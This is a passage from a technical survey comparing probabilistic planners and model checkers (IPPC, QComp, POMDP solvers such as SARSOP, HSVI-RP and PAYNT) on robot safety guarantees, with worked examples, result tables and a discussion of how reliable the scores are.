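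The 2004 winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities while planning. It made the model deterministic, found a plan with an ordinary planner and followed it until something unexpected happened, then replanned from the new state. This works well if the agent can recover from every surprise, but it can fail badly if there are dead ends. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux later designed the TriangleTireworld domain to expose this weakness. Its shortest route has too few spare tyres, so a replanner that takes it is likely to get stuck.

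The competition switched to RDDL in 2011 and used it again in 2014, 2018 and 2023, according to *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym* (2023), a tutorial from ICAPS, the main planning conference. In these editions, planners collect reward over runs of a fixed length, so a failure matters only to the extent that it reduces that reward.

This can favour the riskier policy. Suppose the three-state robot earns one point for every step it spends at the goal, and the short route takes one step and the long route six. In a run of 40 steps, the expected rewards are

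$$
\text{short: } 0.9\times 39=35.1,\qquad \text{long: } 0.98\times 34\approx 33.3.
$$

The short route scores higher, although it crashes five times as often. If a run lasts 100 steps instead, the long route scores higher, 92.1 to 89.1, even though each route's crash probability is unchanged.

The organisers of the 2023 International Planning Competition used software that turns an RDDL file into a simulator with the same interface as many reinforcement learning environments. The competition's *Competition Instance Generators* describes eight domains, with some instances released in advance and others unseen. *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* notes that DiSProD won. To choose actions, DiSProD computes an approximate probability distribution over future states rather than sampling individual runs.

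### How PROST chooses an action

PROST, developed by Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich, is an online planner, which means that it plans during the run, for the current state only. It does the following at each step:

1. It simulates a run in the model, starting from the current state. In each state $s$, it balances actions that have done well so far against actions it has rarely tried. The standard rule for this picks the action with the highest value of
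$$
\hat Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},
$$
where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count earlier visits to the state and uses of the action there, and $c$ controls how much the planner explores.
2. It uses the result to update the estimates for the states and actions on that run.
3. It repeats this until its time is up, then sends the action with the best estimate to the server.
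4. It receives the next state and starts again.

Online planning suits the IPPC because the planner needs good actions only for the states it meets. Thirty runs of 40 steps involve at most 1,200 decisions, even if the model has billions of states. A planner that computes a complete policy may run out of time before it can act.

The 2014 competition scored planners on each problem from 0, for doing no better than acting at random or doing nothing, to 1, for the highest average reward of any planner. *IPPC 2014 Presentation Discrete* gives the new version of PROST a score of 0.825 and its 2011 version 0.769. G-Pack, a collection of methods that includes a relative of LRTDP, came next with 0.734. The margins of error are about 0.07 to 0.08, so these results don't establish a large difference between the planners.

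PROST's estimates approach the correct values given unlimited time, but their error after one second is unknown. If it simulates the long route 20 times, there is a probability of $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67, that no run crashes and the estimate leaves out crashes entirely. PROST's initial estimates can miss crashes too, because they come from a search that assumes every action has its most likely outcome. PROST also never produces a complete policy that another tool could check. A high score therefore provides no upper bound on the probability of failure.

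### What planners gain from probabilities

If nobody requires a guarantee, a simpler model may be good enough. Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning* (2014), compared three ways of handling random outcomes:

- Fast Downward planned without chance and replanned after surprises. One version could choose any possible outcome of an action, and the other assumed the most likely one.
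- MyND used fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, which lists the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It looked for a policy under which the goal always remains reachable, so the policy may have to retry actions but never enters a dead end.
- PROST used the full probabilistic model and had one second for each action.

Each planner made 100 runs on every problem. Besides TriangleTireworld, the domains were MobileManipulation, where a robot tidies a house, and EarthObservation, where a satellite photographs regions in changing weather. At each step before reaching the goal, the planner lost one point, plus another for each unmet part of the goal, so rewards closer to zero are better. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the number of runs that ended in a dead end.

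| Problem | Fast Downward, any outcome | Fast Downward, likeliest outcome | MyND | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleTireworld 7 | −14 (95) | −14 (95) | −44 (0) | −36 (0) |
| TriangleTireworld 15 | −30 (99) | −30 (99) | no policy found | −76 (10) |
| MobileManipulation 5 | −190 (88) | −191 (0) | −217 (0) | −805 (0) |
| EarthObservation 20 | out of memory | −2,871 (0) | −1,144 (0) | −814 (0) |

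The reward is misleading by itself because Hertle and colleagues averaged it only over runs that avoided dead ends. On the largest tyre problem, Fast Downward has by far the best reward, but only one of its 100 runs avoided a dead end. Over all 15 tyre problems, Fast Downward reached a dead end in 1,254 of 1,500 runs, compared with 59 for PROST.

The number of dead ends a planner reaches is also misleading on its own. PROST reached none in MobileManipulation, but it took no useful actions from the fifth problem onwards. The robot needed many steps before its reward improved, and PROST's heuristic looked only a few steps ahead. Fast Downward did well in that domain when it assumed that each action would have its most likely outcome. Risky actions were most likely to lead to dead ends, so it never chose them. The same assumption failed in EarthObservation because photographing a region in bad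 weather would most likely produce no picture, so the planner couldn't find a proper plan.

MyND never got stuck on the smaller tyre problems, so listing the possible outcomes was enough to avoid dead ends there. It found no policy within 30 minutes for the eight largest tyre problems, while PROST could still act on them and got stuck in 56 of 800 runs. In EarthObservation, PROST had a better average reward than MyND on 17 of 20 problems. Planning with probabilities wasn't always slower. On the largest tyre problem, Fast Downward averaged 103 seconds per run when it could choose any outcome.

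These results support including chance in the model, but they don't isolate the value of the probabilities. Each approach was represented by only one planner, so differences between search methods also affected the results. The team, which included developers of both PROST and MyND, tested only three domains. Probabilities matter most when every option has some risk. MyND's approach would find no acceptable policy for the three-state robot, because both routes can crash and waiting never reaches the goal. A probabilistic planner can still choose the route with the lower crash probability.

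### Scoring tools by the number they compute

*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* (Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports the first QComp. Nine tools, including two planners, competed on 100 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. Of these instances, 36 were MDPs, 36 were models with chance but no choices, and the other 28 combined choices with random or continuous timing. The tools had to compute 62 probabilities, 32 expected rewards and six long-run values.

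Participants proposed instances and knew the final selection in advance. They could enter a tool once with default settings and once with settings chosen for each instance. Each run was limited to 30 minutes on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value, which the organisers computed by the most reliable method available. Participants could challenge these values, and one value turned out to be wrong because of a translation error.

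The 2019 edition allowed tools to use ordinary value iteration with a stopping threshold of 0.000001, although this method doesn't guarantee any error bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues write in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that allowing it effectively penalised tools that used slower methods to guarantee a correct result. The organisers therefore divided the 2020 edition into tracks by precision, keeping the same 100 instances.

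| Track | Largest relative error | Guarantee required | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | always | exact fractions |
| Floating-point correct | $10^{-14}$ | exact apart from rounding | policy iteration |
| ε-correct | $10^{-6}$ | always | optimistic value iteration |
| Probably ε-correct | 0.05 | with probability 0.95 | simulation |
| Often ε-correct | 0.001 | none | ordinary value iteration |

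The required precision changed which tools did well. modes, a simulation tool, solved 27 instances with a permitted error of 5%, but only 19 with 0.1%. The number of simulated runs needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so the stricter limit requires about 2,500 times as many runs.

Only Storm entered the strictest track, and it gave no wrong answers. In the floating-point track, mcsta gave nine wrong answers and Storm gave three. mcsta ran value iteration until the values stopped changing altogether, and on some models with cycles this happened only because of rounding. In the ε-correct track, where tools used algorithms with guaranteed bounds, the only wrong answer came from a version of Storm with fixed settings.

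Storm's standard version automatically selected one of four configurations based on features of the model, such as the number of parallel automata. In the often ε-correct track, it solved 86 instances, compared with 77 for the version with fixed settings. This fits the 2020 experiment by Klauck and colleagues, in which the best way to store a model depended heavily on its structure.

PRISM also switched to decision diagrams for very large models. Its developers lowered the size threshold for switching because they expected QComp's models to suit decision diagrams better than typical verification models do. The results may therefore overstate how well this method works on other models.

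### Heuristic search in a verification competition

An early version of Modysh, the heuristic-search tool in the Modest Toolset, took part in both years under the name Modest FRET-π LRTDP. In 2019 it could compute only maximum goal probabilities. It supported 15 instances and was fastest on three of them. The planner Probabilistic Fast Downward supported nine instances and was fastest on six. Participants had helped choose the instances, so a result based on nine of them is weak evidence.

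By 2020 the Modest tool could also compute minimum probabilities and expected rewards, which raised the number of supported instances to 31. Budde and colleagues report that it solved 11 of these correctly and was fastest on eight. The other 20 ended in a timeout, an error or a wrong answer. mcsta, from the same toolset, solved 62 of its 88 supported instances and was fastest on 26. These comparisons leave out the version of Storm that chose its own settings. The two tools faced different instances, but the results suggest that heuristic search was often very fast when it worked and failed more often than exhaustive analysis.

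Neither competition report names the models on which the tool won or lost. Klauck and colleagues tested the same algorithm, and their results suggest that the tool probably did well on models where some policy is certain to reach the goal, and badly on those with many cycles or few choices.

### Temporal formulas, games and unknown parameters

QComp 2023 moved from basic probabilities to harder problems. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that tool support is still at an early stage for linear temporal logic (LTL), stochastic games and parameter synthesis. A stochastic game models the choices of several players, such as a controller and an attacker. Parameter synthesis is the search for values of unknown probabilities that satisfy a requirement.

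The performance test for stochastic games had 16 instances. The participating tools included Tempest, an extension of Storm that looks for strategies that leave the controller as much freedom as possible. Problems with several objectives, such as minimising cost under a cap on risk, had a larger test, with 66 instances and five tools. The category for parametric models listed four tools and introduced a benchmark set, but didn't measure speed.

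The organisers of QComp 2019 planned to add LTL to the next edition, but neither the 2020 nor the 2023 edition included an experiment on it. QComp therefore has no results that could confirm the lead over PRISM that Baumgartner and colleagues measured for their own planner on LTL constraints.

### What the scores can show about safety

Simulated runs can show how often a planner fails under particular conditions, such as a limit of one second per action, but they are a weak test for rare failures. A robot that crashes with probability 0.02 per run has a 55% chance of completing 30 runs without a crash. Even if all 30 runs succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 0.095 at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.001 at the same confidence would take 2,995 runs without a failure. An average reward provides even less information about safety, because a planner can make up for crashes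 by reaching the goal faster in other runs.

Simulation also can't show whether a safer policy exists. PROST got stuck in 10 of 100 runs on the largest tyre problem, although a route with a spare tyre at every stop would have avoided this. A model checker can determine whether a safer policy exists by computing the lowest failure probability over all policies, and QComp tests this ability directly.

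An answer that QComp counts as correct can still be too imprecise for a safety requirement. Suppose every run ends at the goal or in a failure, and the true goal probability is 0.9999. With a permitted relative error of 0.1%, a tool could report 0.9989, which implies a failure probability of 0.0011, eleven times the true value. It could also report 1, which implies that failure is impossible. To assess a rare failure, the tool should compute the failure probability directly, so that the permitted error is proportional to that probability.

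QComp 2019 and 2020 also didn't test the policies that produce the reported values. A tool could report the correct maximum goal probability and still return a policy that waits forever. The IPPC would detect this policy because it would collect little reward or never reach the goal, but the IPPC doesn't require planners to report a failure probability that could be checked.

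## Comparisons when the state is only partly observed

An MDP policy chooses each action based on the current state. A robot often can't fully observe that state, because its sensors are noisy or a wall hides an obstacle. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a finite set of observations and a function $Z$, where $Z(s',a,o)$ is the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The policy can use only the observations and past actions.

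### Beliefs

Suppose a robot faces two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a staircase, where the robot would crash. Both arrangements are equally likely. The robot can go through a door or take a sensor reading, which indicates the correct door with probability 0.8 and the wrong one otherwise.

The robot's belief $b$ assigns each state the probability that the system is in it, given everything the robot has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

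$$
b'(s')=\frac{Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}Z(s'',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s'')\,b(s)}.
$$

The robot first believes with probability 0.5 that the goal is on the left. If a reading indicates the left door, this rises to

$$
\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.8.
$$

A second reading for the left raises the probability that the left door is correct to 0.94, while a reading for the right instead returns it to 0.5. The probability depends only on the lead $k$, which is how many more readings favour one door than the other. The favoured door is correct with probability $4^k/(4^k+1)$.

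A tool can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable MDP, called the belief MDP. If the system can reach only finitely many beliefs, ordinary model checking solves this MDP. The two-door robot can reach infinitely many beliefs because the lead can grow without limit. It also has no optimal policy, because waiting for a larger lead always increases its probability of reaching the goal, but a robot that takes readings forever never reaches it. The designer can still bring the probability as close to 1 as desired by requiring a large enough lead.

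### A problem no algorithm can solve in general

For a finite MDP, an algorithm can compute the maximum goal probability in polynomial time. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can even approximate this probability for every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited. Even if the probability is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always determine which.

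In outline, the proof turns any computer program into a POMDP. The policy has to reproduce the program's steps, while hidden random tests check for mistakes. If the program halts, some policy succeeds with probability above 2/3, and if it doesn't, every policy's probability of success is below 1/3. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

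It is hard to compute an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the goal when there is no step limit. A tool can compute the best probability within 10 steps, then within 100, and these values approach the true value from below. But in general it can't determine how much allowing more steps would add.

Some related questions are easier. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1. No policy does so for the two-door robot, although its probability of reaching the goal can come arbitrarily close to 1. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, in any POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding failure forever. But as in a fully observed MDP, the policy most likely to avoid failure may be never to move.

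### How discounting changes the preferred policy

Planning researchers usually avoid the problem by discounting. If reaching the goal after $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma=0.95$, then everything after the first 90 steps adds less than 0.01. A tool can ignore those later steps and still bound its error.

However, the discounted value is no longer a probability of success. The table compares policies that send the two-door robot through the favoured door once that door has a given lead.

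| Lead required | Goal probability | Crash probability | Discounted value, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.736 |

Waiting for a lead of two maximizes the discounted value. Waiting for a lead of three would cut the crash probability by almost three quarters, but the extra readings take time and lower that value.

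Discounting also invalidates upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. A tool could prove that no policy has a discounted value above 0.78, even though the robot can reach the goal almost certainly. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that the underestimate can be arbitrarily large. A policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.99 after exactly 200 steps has a discounted value of about 0.00003.

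### Point-based planning methods

Planners use the fact that a fixed plan's success probability is the average of its success probabilities in each hidden state, weighted by the belief. For the two-door robot, "go left" succeeds with probability 1 if the goal is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. "Take one reading and follow it" succeeds with probability 0.8 in either case. If the robot's belief that the goal is on the left is 0.9, the first plan succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. If that belief is 0.5, the second plan is better. A plan's list of success probabilities, one for each hidden state, is called an alpha vector. At any belief, the best vector in a set gives a lower bound on the highest achievable success probability.

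Point-based value iteration improves these vectors only at a sample of beliefs. Each improvement can also raise the lower bound at nearby beliefs, so the planner doesn't need to visit them all.

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) adds an upper bound, which it initialises by assuming that the robot can see the state. Like bounded real-time dynamic programming, it runs trials that favour successors whose bounds are far apart, but in the belief MDP. SARSOP, a widely used planner of this kind, concentrates on beliefs that a near-optimal policy could reach.

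With discounting, HSVI ends a trial at depth $t$ once the gap between the bounds is at most $\epsilon\gamma^{-t}$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this limit exceeds 1 after 90 steps, so every trial ends. Without discounting, the limit stays at 0.01, and a trial can cycle through the same beliefs forever. These loops can also hold the upper bound at 1, as traps do in a fully observed MDP.

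Ho and colleagues' HSVI-RP algorithm adapts the method to undiscounted goal probabilities. It stores beliefs in a graph to recognise loops, limits the depth of each trial, and raises that limit when progress stalls. It also periodically recomputes the upper bounds by value iteration from below, keeping the bounds at the edge of the explored graph fixed. Both bounds are always valid. The lower bound converges if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but the upper bound may never converge.

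### Grids, cut-offs and small controllers

PRISM approximates the belief MDP with a grid of selected beliefs. The maximum goal probability is a convex function of the belief, so a straight line between its values at two grid points lies on or above it. If the value is at most 0.6 at one grid point and at most 1 at the next, it is at most 0.8 halfway between them. Interpolating this way gives an upper bound, and evaluating the resulting policy gives a lower bound. The grid grows quickly with the number of states. If every probability in a belief must be a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 beliefs over two states, 92,378 over ten, and about 20 million over twenty.

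Storm computes its two bounds separately. Its upper bound also comes from a grid, whose resolution can differ between observations. For the lower bound, Storm explores the belief MDP from the initial belief, stops after a set number of beliefs, and assigns each unexplored belief the success probability of some simple policy. For the two-door robot, it could stop at a lead of two and assume the robot then goes through the favoured door, which would give a lower bound of 0.94 at the start.

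PAYNT searches for a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. A controller without memory can at best take one reading and follow it, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A controller with three memory states can wait until one result leads the other by two readings. Storm can compute the success probability of any one controller by ordinary model checking. To avoid testing every controller, PAYNT also analyses groups of controllers, using an MDP that may switch between the controllers in a group during a run. If even this MDP's best success probability is lower than that of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the whole group.

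| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Point-based value iteration | yes | no |
| HSVI and SARSOP | yes | yes, but not valid for the goal probability if discounted |
| HSVI-RP | yes | yes |
| PRISM, belief grid | yes | yes |
| Storm, exploration with cut-offs | yes | no |
| Storm, belief grid | no | yes |
| PAYNT | yes | no |

Ho and colleagues write that PRISM's bounds are guaranteed to converge, while Fijalkow and colleagues write that neither PRISM nor Storm guarantees this in general. The undecidability result supports the second account, because if both bounds always converged, a user could approximate the value of any POMDP by waiting until they were close.

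### SARSOP as a model checker

In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) used a planner for a verification task. They combined the POMDP with an automaton for an LTL formula, which turned the formula into a reachability goal, and ran SARSOP on the result with a discount factor of 1. The robot doesn't have to observe whether the conditions in the formula hold, because its belief also covers the automaton's state.

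One study compared SARSOP with the grid algorithm behind PRISM's method on a 3-by-3 grid world, where the robot sees its position only approximately. It varied the belief grid's resolution from 1 to 8 and gave SARSOP different precision targets. The grid algorithm took much longer to reach a given precision, and its number of beliefs grew exponentially. This is a single small problem, but the growth is expected given the size of belief grids.

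They also ran SARSOP alone on larger problems. In one, a drone must reach a corner without being detected by a ground agent that it can see only at close range. In another, a rover must collect a good rock and reach an exit, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance.

| Problem | States | Lower bound | Gap to upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 10 by 10 | 101 | 0.904 | 0.0099 | 207 s |
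| Drone, 5 by 5 | 626 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 96 s |
| Drone, 7 by 7 | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 12,588 s |
| Rover, 7 by 7 | 12,545 | 0.990 | 0.0009 | 78 s |

The larger drone problem has a fifth as many states as the rover problem but took 160 times as long, and SARSOP reached its memory limit before the gap fell to the target of 0.01. The unseen agent could be in many positions, so the drone's beliefs spread over more states. In 10,000 simulated runs on the grid world, the policy's success rate approached SARSOP's lower bound.

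Bouton and colleagues write that SARSOP could reach any precision with enough time. Ho and colleagues object that its convergence guarantee holds only with discounting. The small gaps in the table are still useful evidence about the models it covers, but they don't predict what will happen on a model with more loops.

### Combining exploration with controller search

Belief exploration and controller search fail on different problems. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes a small POMDP with infinitely many reachable beliefs, where always taking the same action is optimal. PAYNT, which searches for controllers, finds the optimal policy in under a second, while Storm, which explores beliefs, explores 1,000 of them and returns a slightly worse policy. In another example, the belief MDP has only nine states, but PAYNT has to consider about 20 billion candidate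 controllers.

SAYNT alternates between PAYNT, which searches for controllers, and Storm, which explores beliefs. By default, each search lasts 60 seconds and each exploration lasts 10. The best controller PAYNT finds gives Storm better values for the beliefs it leaves unexplored. Storm's policy then indicates which actions PAYNT should try first and how much memory the controller may need. In the nine-belief example, this information reduced the number of model-checking queries PAYNT needed to find the optimum from 105 to 23.

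The table shows the results on Lanes+, where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible on average. Each method had 15 minutes.

| Method | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| Storm | 18,870 |
| PAYNT | 8,223 |
| Storm with PAYNT's controller | 6,471 |
| SAYNT | 4,805 |

SAYNT's result is optimal, but its developers built Lanes+ from larger versions of the two examples, so it suits the combination unusually well. Across their wider benchmark set, SAYNT improved the value by up to 40% and used about a quarter of the memory that belief exploration needed. The set excludes problems that Storm or PAYNT solved optimally within seconds, so it doesn't measure how often the combination is necessary.

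### Separate tests at QComp 2023

The POMDP part of QComp 2023 covered PRISM, Storm and PAYNT, but gave each tool a different problem. In the competition report, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that the tools' methods and features differ so much that a direct comparison would be misleading. Instead, they measured how each tool's results changed as they varied one setting, with limits of one hour and 32 GB of memory.

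- PRISM minimised an expected cost on a 4-by-4 grid. Finer belief grids generally tightened both bounds but greatly increased the running time. Above a resolution of 11, PRISM ran out of time or memory.
- Storm maximised a goal probability in a 10-by-10 refuelling problem. Its upper bound improved with resolution until it ran out of memory above 5. Exploring more beliefs raised its lower bound, mostly at small sizes, and running time grew roughly in proportion.
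- PAYNT had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle on a 4-by-4 grid. Adding some memory to the controller helped a great deal, but further memory helped much less, and PAYNT timed out above size 5.

In these tests, extra precision quickly required much more computation, even on small problems. The tests can't establish which tool is better, and they included no planner from the AI community. According to the report, those planners focus on discounted objectives, often with a limited number of steps.

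### Undiscounted search against five alternatives

Ho and colleagues ran a direct comparison on 11 POMDPs. They first tested whether a discount factor close to 1 would be good enough, giving SARSOP 15 minutes per problem. The table shows SARSOP's lower and upper bounds on two of the problems, one in which a robot must avoid obstacles on a 20-by-20 grid and one in which a robot with limited energy crosses a 6-by-6 grid with charging stations.

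| Method | Obstacles, 20 by 20 | Refuelling, 6 by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SARSOP, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.332–0.380 | 0.39–0.39 |
| SARSOP, $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.709–0.721 | 0.63–0.63 |
| SARSOP, $\gamma=0.99999$ | 0.781–0.782 | 0.20–0.98 |
| SARSOP, $\gamma=1-10^{-16}$ | 0–1 | 0.18–0.98 |
| HSVI-RP, no discounting | 0.782–0.783 | 0.672–0.672 |

A lower discount factor made SARSOP converge to the wrong value. With a factor of 0.99, its upper bound on the obstacle problem was less than half the true goal probability. A factor very close to 1 often kept the bounds from converging, and the best setting differed between the two problems.

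The main experiment compared HSVI-RP with PRISM, PAYNT, SAYNT and Storm's separate methods for lower and upper bounds. Each run could use one processor core for up to two hours, on a machine with 32 GB of memory. The table shows seven of the problems.

| Problem | PRISM | PAYNT, lower | SAYNT, lower | Storm, upper | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 4 by 4 | 0.21–1.0 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.928–0.928 |
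| Obstacles, 20 by 20 | no result | 0.524 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.782–0.783 |
| Rover | no result | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75–0.75 |
| Drone, sees 1 cell | no result | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.942 | 0.884–0.957 |
| Drone, sees 2 cells | no result | 0.963 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.964–0.976 |
| Refuelling, 8 by 8 | no result | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.509 | 0.445–0.446 |
| Refuelling, 20 by 20 | no result | 0.018 | 0.204 | 0.999 | 0.328–0.999 |

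HSVI-RP brought its bounds within about 0.001 of each other on eight of the 11 problems. On the small obstacle problem it needed 194 beliefs and less than a second, while Storm's lower-bound method explored 10 million beliefs in 118 seconds. PRISM returned no result on six problems.

On the drone problems, SAYNT found policies with higher success probabilities than HSVI-RP did, and Storm proved tighter upper bounds. For the drone that sees two cells, their combined results put the maximum success probability between 0.971 and 0.974, a narrower range than HSVI-RP's. On the largest refuelling problem, HSVI-RP had the best lower bound, but its upper bound of 0.999 gave almost no information.

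Having both an upper and a lower bound also lets a tool stop once it has found a near-optimal policy. SAYNT found near-optimal policies for four problems within 377 seconds, but ran until the two-hour limit because it had no way to check that they were near-optimal. The results strongly support combining upper and lower bounds in one search, but they come from HSVI-RP's developers, who used a randomised version of the algorithm only for the drone problems and reported averages over ten runs.

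### POMDPs with guaranteed approximation

Recent theoretical results show that approximation is always possible for some types of POMDP. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies models in which every action has some chance of revealing the exact state. When the goal is defined on beliefs and the number of steps is fixed, it gives an approximation algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of states. With ten states and a permitted error of 0.01, one factor in the time bound is $10^{18}$, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the algorithm is practical.

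Fijalkow and colleagues removed the limit on the number of steps for another class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs. In these, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once a robot knows the state, it never loses track of it, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. The two-door robot belongs to this class because the goal stays behind the same door. The class also includes a robot that sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several MDPs describes them, provided it has a prior probability for each.

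Their algorithm explores beliefs forward from the initial one and maintains a lower and an upper bound, as some of the practical tools do. It needs special rules for the end components of a smaller, finite MDP that records which states the robot considers possible but not how likely each one is. In some of these components, the robot can stay long enough to learn as much as the observations could ever reveal. In the others, it can reach only finitely many beliefs. The rules treat the two cases differently, and the paper proves that the algorithm can then always bring the bounds as close together as required.

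The rover problem fits the definition if the rover moves without error and the rocks' quality never changes by chance. The obstacle grids in Ho's experiment don't fit, because an attempted move can leave the robot where it was without the robot detecting the failure.

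## Making a policy with one tool and checking it with another

A designer can use a planner to produce a policy and a model checker to compute how likely that policy is to fail. Checking one policy is much easier than finding the best one, because the checker doesn't have to compare actions.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the chain moves from $s$ to $t$ with probability

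$$
P_\pi(s,t)=\sum_{a\in A(s)}\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,t).
$$

Take the three-state robot and the cheapest policy that keeps its crash probability within 0.05. This policy takes the short route with probability 0.375 and the long route otherwise, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_\pi(\text{start},\text{crash})&=0.375\times 0.1+0.625\times 0.02=0.05,\\
P_\pi(\text{start},\text{goal})&=0.375\times 0.9+0.625\times 0.98=0.95.
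\end{aligned}
$$

In a larger chain, the checker finds the failure probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, as policy iteration does when it evaluates a policy. The checker also needs only the states that the policy can reach. If a policy for the building with 105 million states can reach 500 of them, the chain has 500 states. For a policy with memory, each state of the chain combines an MDP state with a memory state.

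A separate check can expose a policy that doesn't achieve its reported value. If a planner reports a goal probability of 0.98 for the three-state robot but returns the policy that waits forever, the checker computes 0.

The check also provides the lower bound that LRTDP lacks. In the hall example, LRTDP's upper bound after three trials was 0.835. A model checker can compute that always trying the ramp succeeds with probability $5/6$, or about 0.833. This policy's success probability is therefore within 0.002 of the best possible.

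### Adding chance to a finished plan

If a policy fails the check, something has to change it. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, built a system that does this for a vineyard in Portugal. Workers harvest grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. The mission has to succeed with probability at least 0.95. The system works in three steps:

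1. ENHSP, a planner that handles numbers but not chance, assigns the tasks and chooses routes with the least travel.
2. The system converts this plan into a Markov chain by adding each task's success probability and a limit on the number of attempts.
3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines good candidates, tries different limits. For each candidate, PRISM computes the probability of success and the expected cost.

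The limits matter because each attempt by the robot to photograph a vine succeeds with probability 0.97. With one attempt at each of three vines, the robot photographs all three with probability $0.97^3\approx 0.913$, which is too low. With two attempts at each, the probability is $(1-0.03^2)^3\approx 0.997$.

Vázquez and colleagues compared this system with PRISM on the full MDP, in which PRISM also chooses who does what. The table gives average times and the size of the largest chain the system might have to check.

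| Problem | States in full MDP | States in chain | Time, full MDP | Time, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, 1 worker, 1 robot | 35,081 | 14 | 197 s | 104 s |
| 2 tasks, 1 worker, 1 robot, more retries | 134,581 | 36 | 129 s | 106 s |
| 3 tasks, 2 workers, 2 robots | 270 million | 398 | timeout | 885 s |
| 10 tasks, 2 workers, 2 robots | out of memory | 1.8 million | no result | 130 s |

Despite these savings, the hybrid system can miss solutions that the full MDP finds, because ENHSP assigns the tasks before the system considers chance. In the first problem, ENHSP gave all the work to the robot, and the hybrid system found only one solution. The full MDP produced three, including plans that used the worker, who is more reliable but costs more. The genetic algorithm can't recover these plans because it changes only the number of attempts.

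Splitting the problem also doesn't remove state explosion. With randomly placed tasks, the typical time for verification and search rose from about 80 minutes for ten tasks to about four days for thirteen.

The system keeps the other verified plans in case something changes during the mission. In one simulated mission, a worker failed a task twice and had no attempts left, so the system switched to a stored plan that allowed another attempt. Later the worker grew tired, and the success probability of one task fell to 0.89. The system kept the task assignment but searched for new limits. It had to run ENHSP again only when a new rule required a success probability of at least 0.9 for every assignment.

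### Using the model checker as the planner

A model checker can also produce the policy itself. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) did this for office robots in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, with an implementation built on PRISM. Their MDP is based on a map of important locations. Models learned from data give the probability of getting from one location to the next at a given time of day, and the expected travel time.

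The designer states the task in co-safe LTL, the part of LTL for tasks that a robot can complete in a finite number of steps. In one example, the robot must visit locations 1, 6 and 18 and stay out of location 0 until it has visited all three. The software combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula. It then runs a version of value iteration that strictly prioritizes the probability of completion over progress, and progress over expected time or cost.

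Partial progress matters when a task can no longer be completed. Suppose a robot has to check three offices, one of which is locked with probability 0.2, so no policy can complete the task with probability above 0.8. A robot that tries this office first and gives up if it is locked achieves 0.8, but checks only $0.8\times 3=2.4$ offices on average. If it goes on to check the other two, the probability of completing the task is still 0.8, but the average rises to 2.8.

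Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two uses of model checking outside the laboratory. In a long-running project, mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly ran model checking within their control software as their maps changed. In a sea trial, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors did better with policies from such a system than with existing hand-designed policies.

When one tool computes both the policy and its guarantee, only one model is needed, but a programming error can affect both results. A second tool can guard against this by recomputing the probability from the exported policy.

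### Blocking risky actions during the run

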